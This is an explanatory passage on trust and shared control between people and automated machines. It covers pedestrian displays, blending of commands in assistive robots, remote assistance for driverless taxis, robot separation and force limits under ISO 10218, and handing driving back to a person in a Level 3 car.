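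These displays serve bystanders better than supervisors. A worker walking past a forklift mainly needs to know where it will go, and an accurate projection shows this even if the forklift is taking the wrong pallet. A supervisor also needs to know whether the plan is right. As with the green line on the windscreen, clearly showing a bad plan could make the supervisor trust it more.

### Telling pedestrians what a car will do

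Automated vehicles may have no attentive driver to make eye contact with, so engineers have proposed external displays for pedestrians. The simplest is a lamp that shows only that the car is driving itself. Others show that the car is braking or will stop, and some display an instruction to walk.

Pedestrians already learn a lot from a car's movement. Michael Clamann and colleagues (2017) tested displays on a vehicle and found that people deciding whether to cross still relied largely on familiar cues such as the vehicle's distance. A car can make these cues clearer by braking slightly earlier and harder than it needs to, which is a form of legible motion.

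People may rely more on a display once it has proved reliable. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022), Anees Kaleefathullah and colleagues put 60 people in a walk-in simulator, where each made 50 crossing decisions. On some trials, a display on the car lit up when the car was going to yield. People trusted the car more with the display, and those who saw it light up before the car began to brake crossed earlier than those who saw it light up afterwards.

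On two trials, the display lit up but the car did not stop. The first time this happened, 35% of participants stepped onto the road. The car was visibly not slowing down, so many of them were probably watching the display instead. Their trust fell afterwards, but the same mistake on a real street could be fatal.

The simulator may have exaggerated the effect, because nobody could get hurt and people saw the display many times in one session. But pedestrians who see such displays every day for years would have far more practice in trusting them.

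An instruction to walk creates a further problem, because a pedestrian it wasn't meant for may see it and be about to step in front of a different car. The instruction may also not account for a cyclist overtaking on the far side. A message about the car itself, such as "stopping", avoids some of these problems by leaving the decision to the pedestrian. It would be safer still if it appeared only after the car had begun to brake, so that people could check it against the car's movement.

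### Distraction and habituation

A display takes attention away from the situation it describes. At 70 miles per hour, the speed in Kunze and colleagues' simulation, a car travels 31 metres during a one-second glance at the gauge. Manhua Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator study of 39 drivers, who preferred more information but might respond more slowly to hazards when they received it. Designers therefore cannot choose between displays by asking drivers which they like best.

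Drivers may also misunderstand a display even when they look at it carefully. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reported in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) that drivers do not always understand important information on the displays of existing systems.

People gradually stop noticing a signal they see all the time, a problem called habituation. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it. They propose displays that people can notice from the corner of their eye. These would require fewer glances, but drivers might stop noticing them too.

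Familiarity can also raise trust even when the system has not improved. Jansen, Colley and colleagues had 50 people watch driving videos twice a day for three days, with graphics that showed how uncertain the car was about nearby pedestrians and vehicles. Trust and perceived safety still rose with repeated viewing. The participants watched from a safe place and never had to take over, so they had little reason to become more wary.

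*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) reports a simulator experiment with systems that were 100%, 75% or 50% reliable. Higher reliability raised drivers' trust but lowered their awareness of the situation. A confidence display could therefore become less effective as the car improves, because drivers who seldom see it change have less reason to look at it.

Researchers have tested most of these displays for less than an hour, and even Jansen and colleagues' study lasted only three days. A carmaker could learn more from its own vehicles by recording whether drivers who have used the display for six months still look up when the confidence level drops, and whether they do so as quickly as in the first week.

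## Sharing control by degrees

A display shows people what a machine is doing, but they must still either let it act or take over. Engineers have built several arrangements between these two extremes. In shared control, the person and the machine both influence the same movement at the same time. In adjustable autonomy, they hand whole functions, such as steering, back and forth. One person can also supervise many machines and help each one briefly, as staff at driverless taxi companies do.

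### Blending two commands

Someone with little use of their hands might guide a robot arm towards a cup with a joystick. This is slow, because a joystick controls only a few directions at once. The robot can help by inferring which cup the person wants, working out its own command and blending the two:

executed command = (1 − a) × user's command + a × robot's command

The robot's share of control, a, runs from 0 (full user control) to 1 (full robot control). It usually rises with the robot's confidence in the goal it has inferred. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes this kind of blending as the de facto standard in shared control, with many uses in powered wheelchairs.

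Blending can go badly wrong when the robot infers the wrong goal. Suppose the user commands 0.2 metres per second to the left, the robot commands 0.1 to the right, and a is 0.7:

0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.1 = −0.01 metres per second

The arm moves to the right at 1 centimetre per second, although the user is commanding twice the robot's speed in the opposite direction. The user sees that the arm has almost stopped but can't tell whether the robot has picked the wrong cup, is avoiding an obstacle or has broken down.

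The system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) limits a to 0.8, because earlier studies found that users like to keep control and correct the robot. Users who want the robot to take over can let go of the joystick. The limit guarantees them some influence, but not that they can overrule the robot. In the example, an a of 0.8 would move the arm right at 0.04 metres per second, and the user would have to command more than 0.4 metres per second to move it left. Reducing a whenever the user keeps steering against the robot might work better, since this suggests that the inferred goal is wrong.

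*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) warns that blending the user's action with the robot's may produce a worse action than either one alone. If a wheelchair user steers left around a pillar and the software steers right, averaging their commands sends the wheelchair into the pillar.

Choosing *a* is hard. The right value depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and how uncertain the robot is, according to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022). Some engineers use a fixed value. In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), the operator and the obstacle-avoidance software each have a half share, which the researchers chose by rule of thumb. With equal shares, if the operator commanded 0.4 metres per second and the software commanded a stop, the robot would still move at 0.2 metres per second.

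Blending can also affect what a robot learns. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a person watches a robot perform a learned task and corrects it when necessary. The robot executes a blend of the correction and its own command, then trains further on the blended movement. An older method, HG-DAgger, gives the person full control during a correction. Blending may make corrections smoother, but it could also make them misleading if the robot's command has a large share of the blend. With the numbers above, if the person pushed left, the robot would record a movement to the right as the correction.

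### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that waits until it is confident about the user's goal may not help until the user has almost reached it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani et al., 2015) proposes a robot that instead keeps a probability for each possible goal and chooses the movement with the best expected result across all of them.

Suppose cups A and B stand side by side in front of the arm. The table below shows how many seconds the task would still take after each possible movement.

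| Next movement | If the user wants A | If the user wants B | Expected, A 50% likely | Expected, A 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Towards A | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Towards B | 5.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

When the user is equally likely to want either cup, the robot moves straight ahead, which is useful in both cases. It turns towards cup A once the probability that the user wants A passes about 86%. A robot that scales its help by its confidence in one goal would give little help at 50%.

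The researchers treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, as Chen and colleagues did to plan around a person's trust. Solving it exactly would take too much computation, so the robot plans as if the goal will be revealed after its next movement. As a result, it never moves just to find out what the user wants. This shortcut is reasonable with a joystick, because the user keeps providing evidence of the goal anyway.

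In a user study, people using the method completed tasks with a robot arm faster and with less joystick input than when the robot predicted one goal and blended its commands with theirs. But their ratings were mixed, and they described a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly. A later paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), extended the method to people and robots working side by side. With it, users spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often than with methods that first predict a goal and then act on it.

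In 2012, Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues found a similar split among people with spinal cord injuries who used an assistive arm. The automatic mode took less effort, but people who used the manual mode were more satisfied.

These preferences do not necessarily reflect undertrust. Someone may believe the robot would reach the cup faster and still want to do it themselves, particularly if they depend on other people for much of the day. A designer who measured only speed would give the robot too much control for these users. A simple remedy would be to let each user set the maximum value of a.

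Another reason blending makes trust harder to calibrate is that the user sees only the combined movement, and so cannot tell from a successful grasp how much the robot contributed. Someone who has always had help may not know whether they would have missed the cup without the robot, or the robot without them.

### Feeling what the car is about to do

Haptic shared control makes the machine's contribution easier to notice, because the driver can feel it through the steering wheel. A motor on the steering column applies a torque that depends on how far the wheel is from the angle the software has chosen:

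torque = stiffness × (software's steering angle − actual steering angle)

Suppose the stiffness is 0.2 newton metres per degree. If the software's target angle is 10 degrees to the left and the driver holds the wheel straight, the wheel pulls left with 2 newton metres, which the driver can follow or resist. The pull is slight at a low stiffness, but at a high one the driver needs considerable force to resist it.

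If the car follows old lane markings in roadworks, the driver feels the steering wheel pull towards the cones and can resist it before the car has moved far. A gauge could not warn the driver without drawing their eyes from the road. But the driver can't tell from the pull why the car is turning, and won't feel it with their hands off the wheel.

Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer tested haptic steering in 2012 with 42 people, who drove through curves in a simulator. With haptic steering, people reversed the direction of the wheel 16% less often than when driving manually, and their largest deviation from the intended path was 11% smaller. Full automation reduced that deviation by 35% but left the driver only to supervise. Haptic steering was therefore less precise than full automation but kept the driver involved, which is worthwhile only if involved drivers cope better when the system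 fails.

In a 2015 simulator study by Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, thirty-two people drove with continuous guidance or with guidance that started only when the car was more than half a metre off course. Both kinds prevented large errors, but continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre of the lane, and drivers were more satisfied with it. Near the end of each drive, the researchers switched the guidance off without warning. Drivers then steered worse for a short time after continuous guidance, but not after the other kind.

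Drivers can come to depend on steering guidance even with their hands on the wheel. Guidance that stays off until the car drifts may preserve more of the driver's own steering, but most of the time it gives no sign of what the software would do.

### Passing whole functions back and forth

Under adjustable autonomy, either the person or the machine fully controls a function such as steering at any moment, so a in the blending formula switches between 0 and 1. This avoids the creeping arm and the collision with the pillar, but the person must always know whether they or the machine is in control. A driver who wrongly believes that the car is steering is in more danger than one who feels a weak pull on the wheel.

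Designers have to decide who can initiate a mode change. *VFH+ based shared control* distinguishes human-initiative systems, in which the operator changes modes by pressing a button, from mixed-initiative systems, in which the robot can also change them. Allowing the robot to switch helps when the operator is too busy to notice a problem, but if it switches at the wrong moment, it takes control from an operator who was using it.

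Manolis Chiou, Nick Hawes and Rustam Stolkin compared these approaches for remotely driven robots in a 2021 paper. In simulation, people navigated better, did better at a second task and reported a lower workload when the robot could also change modes. With a real robot, the researchers found that the operator and the robot could conflict over control. If the operator slowed down to inspect something, the robot might take over because progress was slow. The operator would take control back, progress would still be slow, and the robot would take over again.

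Possible triggers for a change of mode include slow progress, a weak radio link, low system confidence, signs that the operator is overloaded, and the edge of the operational design domain. A trigger based on performance, such as slow progress, works whatever the cause of the problem, but it also responds to behaviour that only looks like a problem. Triggers based on a map or the weather are easier for people to anticipate.

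A single threshold can make the machine switch repeatedly between modes. Suppose a robot drives itself whenever its confidence is above 0.70, and five readings in a row are 0.72, 0.68, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.73. It would change modes four times. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, using one threshold to enter a mode and another to leave it. If the robot starts driving above 0.80 and hands control back below 0.60, none of these readings causes a change.

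The drawback is a delay, because a robot that is already driving would continue at a confidence of 0.62 even though it could not start at that level. The lower threshold therefore has to be high enough for the robot to perform safely until the change is complete. A sudden fault should bypass the thresholds. If the robot hands control to someone in the driving seat, it must also allow for the time that person needs to get ready.

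### One person and many machines

When machines can work alone for long periods, one person can look after several. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. If a robot can work for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, one person could look after at most (600 + 30) ÷ 30 = 21 such robots, a number called the fan-out.

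Supervisors spend much of their interaction time thinking. Olsen and Goodrich divide this time into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the instruction. They suggest that the need to understand each new situation is probably the main limit on fan-out. Software can choose the robot that appears to need the most help, but it might then keep choosing one with a broken wheel that the supervisor should abandon.

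Because thinking is hard to time, researchers can instead calculate interaction time from the number of robots a person keeps busy. Olsen and Wood describe a method of this kind in *Fan-out*. If the supervisor in the example keeps only 11 robots working, the formula gives an interaction time of 600 ÷ (11 − 1) = 60 seconds. If each instruction takes 30 seconds to give, the supervisor probably spends the other 30 finding the right robot and working out what has happened to it.

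Trust also affects fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who do not trust a robot intervene sooner. If robots can work alone for 10 minutes, a supervisor who checks each one after 2 minutes can manage only 5 robots. A supervisor who leaves each one for 20 minutes could apparently manage 41, but every robot would perform badly about half the time. A supervisor's trust therefore has to match how long the robots can work alone.

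The maximum of 21 also assumes that requests arrive one at a time and evenly spaced. Real requests bunch together, and robots then wait in a queue. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the fan-out measure assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms.

In a standard queueing model, the number of robots per supervisor strongly affects how long a robot waits for help. The model assumes that a robot works for an average of 10 minutes before it needs help and that the supervisor spends an average of 30 seconds helping it, with both times varying randomly. With 21 robots, the average wait is about 95 seconds, and about 17 robots are working at any moment. With 10 robots, the average wait is about 19 seconds. The longer wait might be acceptable in a warehouse, but a car blocking a junction could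 cause serious trouble in that time.

### Advice for driverless taxis

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks employ people to help their vehicles from a distance. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice, such as whether a lane is closed, and the vehicle's software decides how to drive. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates. A delayed or broken connection is much more dangerous in remote driving, because the vehicle needs a constant stream of commands.

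In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how they use remote staff, and his office published its findings in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven companies said their software normally does the driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its remote staff can only advise, and that a truck that gets no answer will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. At Motional, the car usually stops or slows to a crawl and proposes a plan, which the remote worker can approve or replace.

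| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle directly? | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | They can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast road at 2 mph; never used outside training | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
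| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's office argues that these delays are a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 30 mph would travel almost 7 metres between sending an image and receiving a command, even if the remote driver reacted instantly. When an agent advises a stationary car, the network delay matters less than the agent's response time. Waymo says in its letter that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, during which a pedestrian could walk into the path that the agent is about to suggest. The car must therefore check the scene again before it acts on the answer.

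Staffing is harder to assess. Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. About half of its agents work in the Philippines. Agents take the next request from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars, so a busy neighbourhood need not overload one person.

These figures do not show how often the cars need help. Waymo's fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. If every request took 30 seconds and the agents were always busy, they could answer about one request for every 3 miles, but the true rate could be anywhere below that. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen and that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, but it treats the numbers as confidential. None of the seven companies disclosed how often its remote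 staff intervene.

Motional gave a more specific but still incomplete answer. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests the software has improved at avoiding obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions has fallen.

A shared pool of remote staff does not help when many cars need assistance for the same reason. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark. Waymo reported that its cars sent a surge of requests to confirm it was safe to proceed, and that the backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion. Average staffing levels are a poor guide to how well a company can handle such a surge. As a precaution, Zoox offers fewer taxis when its remote staff are too busy, according to its letter.

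### When the advice is wrong

The companies told Markey that their software would reject unsafe advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows a gap in this protection. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

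An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to automated cars. A month earlier, Waymo had told regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after problems with school buses.

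Markey's office asks whether the connection was slow or the agent lacked a US driving licence. The agent was in Michigan, so the extra delay in connecting to the Philippines was not a factor. A slow connection also seems unlikely to be the cause, because the car had already stopped and the arms were still out when it drove on.

A car can check whether a suggested path is clear of obstacles, but it is harder to check an answer to a question it has asked because its own software is unsure. It could still combine the answer with its own evidence. Suppose the software gives a 70% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

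0.7 × 0.05 ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.11

An 11% chance of passing children at an active bus stop is too high, so the car should wait or ask someone else. A second "No" would reduce the chance below 1% if the two agents' mistakes were independent. They might not be if both agents saw the same poor image.

The companies said little about other incidents. Motional reported no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo and May Mobility called the details confidential, and Aurora answered only that its staff do not operate the trucks. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, the NTSB reported that a remote agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Remote assistance is not designed to prevent such a collision, because the car has to brake long before anyone could answer a request.

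Remote staff also cannot advise a car that does not recognise that it needs help, such as one that treats a closed lane as open. Nusca (2026) reports in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several had entered an active construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city. It had already restricted them after similar incidents in May, but the department said Waymo's corrections had not stopped cars from entering construction zones.

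Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that companies could earn more trust by being open about the limits of their technology, including its use of remote staff. Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate. He is also preparing a bill with standards for delays, staff qualifications and reporting, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The number of requests for help per mile would show how much the cars depend on people. Regulators would also need to know how often the agents' answers were wrong, and how often a car should have asked for help but did not.

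## Slowing and stopping robots near people

A worker beside a robot arm may have less than half a second to react if the arm moves towards them. Robots that work near people therefore need safeguards that do not depend on anyone intervening. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person gets closer and stops before the two can touch. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but only within limits on force and pressure.

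### Keeping a safe distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before the person reaches it:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances

Reaction time is how long the system takes to detect the person and start braking, and stopping time is how long the braking takes. The allowances cover how far a hand could reach in before the sensor detects it, and errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

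Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the reaction time is 0.1 seconds and the allowances add up to 0.25 metres.

| | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | 0.30 s | 0.15 s |
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Allowances | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.14 m | 0.74 m |

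Most of the difference arises because the person has less time to approach while the slower robot brakes. Even a barely moving robot would need 0.41 metres.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how a robot can also use the formula in reverse, calculating its highest safe speed from its current distance to a person. With the values above, a robot 0.9 metres away could move at about 0.7 metres per second.

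*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the protective field and moves at full speed when the warning field is clear. When someone is in the warning field only, the robot's speed increases linearly with their distance. If the fields end at 0.5 and 1.3 metres, the robot moves at half speed when the person is 0.9 metres away.

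All these distances depend on how fast the designer assumes people can move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed a maximum of 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. That assumption would cut the 1.14 metres in the table to 0.82, but someone who stumbled towards the robot could move faster.

### Limiting the force of contact

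Where people and robots have to work closer than this, engineers limit how hard the robot can press or strike. They distinguish quasi-static contact, which traps a body part, from transient contact, after which the body part can recoil. A limit on force also limits the robot's speed:

highest speed = maximum force × √[(1 ÷ robot's mass + 1 ÷ body part's mass) ÷ stiffness]

The masses are effective masses, meaning the mass that each side brings to the collision. Stiffness is how strongly the body part resists being compressed. Suppose the robot's effective mass is 5 kilograms and the maximum force is 150 newtons. These are made-up values for three kinds of contact:

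| | Effective mass | Stiffness | Highest robot speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 0.6 kg | 75,000 N/m | 0.75 m/s |
| Chest | 40 kg | 25,000 N/m | 0.45 m/s |
| Hand held against a table | Cannot recoil | 75,000 N/m | 0.24 m/s |

A robot can safely move fastest when the body part it might hit is a free hand, because the hand is light and moves away on impact. If the hand is against a table, the robot can safely move at only a third of that speed.

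Pressure matters as well as force. A force of 150 newtons spread over a square centimetre of rubber may only press the skin, while the same force on the edge of a metal sheet could cut it. Rounded edges, soft coverings and larger contact areas reduce pressure.

Whether a robot arm is safe depends on how it is used. A worker who has been bumped harmlessly by an arm may come to trust it in general, but the experience is little evidence that the same arm is safe when it carries a sharp part. In Lee and See's terms, that trust lacks functional specificity.

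### What the current standards require

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who install robots in a workplace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition listed four methods of collaboration but gave few details. In 2016, a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied the distance formula and force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, based on pain thresholds.

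The 2025 edition of Part 2 absorbed this material. The distance formula is now in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must use it. The body limits are in an informative annex, although the main text refers to them. Integrators must also measure contact forces and pressures, and assess the risk of contact with the head and face. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a separate standard.

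The 2025 edition of Part 1 drops the term "collaborative robot". Both parts use "collaborative application" instead, because safety depends on the tool, the task and the layout as well as the arm.

How reliable a robot's safety functions must be depends on its class. Class I robots weigh at most 10 kilograms, exert at most 50 newtons and move at most 250 millimetres per second. All others are Class II and need safety functions at performance level d, which allows less than a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous failure per hour. Hartmann and colleagues expect the new measurements and paperwork to raise engineering costs even for simple installations. They also expect distance monitoring or physical separation to often suit faster work better than force limiting.

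The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress of working with a machine as well as the risk of contact. They should avoid designs that require people to concentrate on monitoring for long periods, which Bainbridge doubted people could do. Where relevant, a machine with some autonomy must also communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why.

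### How a robot's movement affects trust

A robot can satisfy the distance formula and still make people uneasy. Tamio Arai and colleagues (2010) measured skin responses in people who assembled parts near a moving robot arm. To limit mental strain, they recommended a distance of at least 2 metres and a speed below 0.5 metres per second. In the example above, a robot at that speed needs only 0.74 metres to stop in time. However, people may become less tense after weeks beside the same robot.

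In a 2007 experiment by Dana Kulić and Elizabeth Croft, 36 people watched a robot arm move at different speeds. Faster movements made them more anxious, but at high speed they were less anxious when the arm followed a path planned to reduce danger. Planning safer paths may therefore make people more comfortable without slowing the robot down.

Przemyslaw Lasota and Julie Shah (2015) found that planning a robot's path around people can also improve output. Twenty people shared a task with a robot arm that used either standard motion planning or planning that accounted for their expected movements. When the arm planned around them, people finished about 6% sooner and stayed 15% farther from it, and the arm was idle for 17% less time. They also felt safer, which matched the real increase in distance and so was not simply a result of pleasant-looking motion.

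Campagna and colleagues cite earlier studies in which smooth robot movements were easier to predict and gave people more confidence. In their own pouring experiment, they measured smoothness by jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. A protective stop is among the jerkiest movements a robot makes. Slowing the robot gradually through a warning field makes these stops rarer and lets the worker see the robot responding.

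None of these experiments tested unexplained stops. A worker who cannot see why the arm stopped may count the stop as a failure, even though the safety system worked as designed. In Guo and Yang's model of trust, where failures usually weigh more than successes, frequent such stops would keep trust low. A light or a projected boundary could show workers that they have stepped into the protective field.

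Stops that always work can lead people to trust a robot too much. A worker who has seen a robot arm stop every time may reach in front of it without looking, even where a stack of parts blocks the scanner's view. Researchers who study stops should record how often people check the robot before reaching, as well as how much they trust it.

A robot that adapted to each worker's preferences would also need a fixed minimum distance, because someone in a hurry may prefer a fast arm that passes close by. The Machinery Regulation prohibits changes to safety settings that could create a hazard, whether the machine learns them or an operator makes them. The robot could learn to keep farther away than the formula requires, but not closer.

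### Can prediction replace worst-case distances?

Worst-case rules make a robot slow down for a worker who is near it but reaching for something else. Intent prediction could avoid some of these delays. In a 2020 study, *Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction*, people and a robot averaged 0.255 metres apart without prediction, below the study's safety threshold of 0.3 metres. Prediction doubled the average safety score. However, predictors that did not adapt to the person during the task made the robot so conservative that it lost much of its efficiency.

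*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) used the person's acceleration instead of assuming a constant speed. The controller calculates how close the person would get during the robot's worst-case stop, and restricts the robot's commands to keep that distance safe. In simulations and on a real UR10e arm, a version that adjusted the robot's speed had an average path error 63% smaller than a version that made larger evasive movements. This shows that the robot can avoid people while staying close to its planned path, but it doesn't measure how many stops the method prevents.

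Certification is a bigger obstacle. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* notes that existing certifiable methods always assume worst-case human motion. A robot that instead relied on a predicted region could be wrong hundreds of times an hour even if 99% of its forecasts were right. Most of these errors would be harmless because the arm would be elsewhere, but performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

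The two figures also measure different things. Performance levels mainly concern faults in a safety system, whereas a predictor can be wrong even when every component is working. An engineer would have to measure how often wrong forecasts lead to dangerous contact and show that the robot can recognise situations unlike those in its training data. The vision-based system checks for such situations.

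It is safer to use prediction for planning while the distance rule still controls when the robot slows or stops. The robot in *Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) predicts where the person will be and estimates how much its safety controller would slow it down there. It can then choose another path or accept a delay that looks temporary. If the prediction is wrong, the safety controller still slows or stops the robot, so the mistake mostly causes delay. For now, this seems a better use of intent prediction than shortening the protective distance.

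Learned software is starting to take on safety functions. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a monitor that uses 3D sensor data to predict where a collision could happen, then switches the robot between normal speed, reduced speed and a protective stop. As further safeguards, the robot stops when it detects a collision, and the layout keeps it away from people's heads.

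Under the Machinery Regulation, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. It is less clear whether this covers a model that stops learning before it is sold. A July 2026 amendment exempted machinery from the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

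The Social Europe opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves a gap until then. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person, with no record of why. The regulation does require some autonomous machines to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. But the data is only for authorities that request it, so an injured worker might never see it.

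### Workers who defeat the stop

Protective stops also slow production. If an arm stops 30 times an hour for 12 seconds each time, the team loses six minutes an hour. Workers with a target to meet may be tempted to disable the sensor or shrink the protective field.

Bypassing safeguards is common with other machines. In 2006, Germany's statutory accident insurers estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time. The figure may differ for collaborative robots, which people can approach without opening a gate.

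A worker may bypass a stop for reasons other than overtrusting the robot. They may be wary of the arm but more worried about missing a deadline, or they may have concluded that the stops are mostly false alarms. Retraining would do little for someone whose main concern is losing six minutes.

The Machinery Regulation requires that protective devices not be easy to bypass. It also says that they should, if possible, allow essential work without being disabled, which removes a reason to bypass them. ISO 10218 requires safety settings to be protected against unauthorised changes.

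Engineers can also reduce unnecessary stops. The system in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* tracks where people stand and walk in a robot's work area, then proposes new zones and speeds. It compares these with the old ones for cost, cycle time and use of space. For example, if people often cross one corner of the warning field, the arm could slow down there instead of stopping. The new layout would still have to protect people who take routes the system has not recorded.

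### Robots among untrained people

Factory workers can learn where to stand and what a stop means, but hospital visitors and shoppers usually cannot, and children and guests may come near a robot at home. ISO 13482 covers service robots outside industry and medicine, so it applies to a robot that carries linen through a hospital but not to one that treats patients. In June 2026, the 2014 edition was still current, and the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval.

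According to *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019), the 2014 edition suggests that robots should detect people nearby and make a protective stop, and that they should limit their speed and force when close to people. *Towards Using Fast Embedded Model Predictive Control for Human-Aware Predictive Robot Navigation* (2024) notes that a protective stop is sufficient when a person is close. But stopping may not help if the robot is in front of a hospital bed that staff need to move.

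The industrial distance formula also works badly in tight public spaces. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide keeps to one wall of a two-metre corridor. With the earlier values, it could travel at about 0.7 metres per second past one person half a metre wide on the far side. Two people side by side would leave a gap of 0.4 metres, so it would have to stop. If the designer allowed for a child running at 3 metres per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would need a gap of 1.7 metres. Light, slow robots that can touch people safely are therefore more practical there than robots that depend on distance alone.

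The direction of approach matters too. When Kerstin Dautenhahn and colleagues (2006) had a robot bring an object to seated people, they generally disliked a frontal approach and preferred the robot to come from the left or right. A factory worker might get used to a frontal approach over time, but a patient who meets the robot only once can't.

Bystanders also have less legal protection against confusing behaviour. The Machinery Regulation protects anyone in a machine's danger zone from injury, but its requirement to communicate a machine's planned actions covers only operators, meaning people who install, run, clean, repair or move the machine. A visitor passing a robot in a hospital corridor is not an operator, although they are less likely than staff to know what it will do next.

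## Handing the driving back to a person

A robot arm can usually stop where it is when it meets something it can't handle. But stopping on a motorway is dangerous, because the traffic behind may be travelling at 130 km/h. A Level 3 car therefore issues a takeover request and keeps driving while the person in the driving seat gets ready.

A person may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over, so their trust needs to match how reliably the car detects its own limits and how much warning it gives. They also need a realistic idea of how quickly they can be ready to drive.

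### From request to control

Suppose a Level 3 car is approaching roadworks while its driver reads on a phone. The car detects cones it cannot interpret and sounds a takeover request. The driver looks up, puts down the phone, grips the wheel and finds the pedals. Meanwhile, they have to work out what is wrong, which lanes are free and how fast the traffic behind is closing in. They decide whether to brake or steer, act, and steady the car. If they don't respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping in the safest place it can reach.

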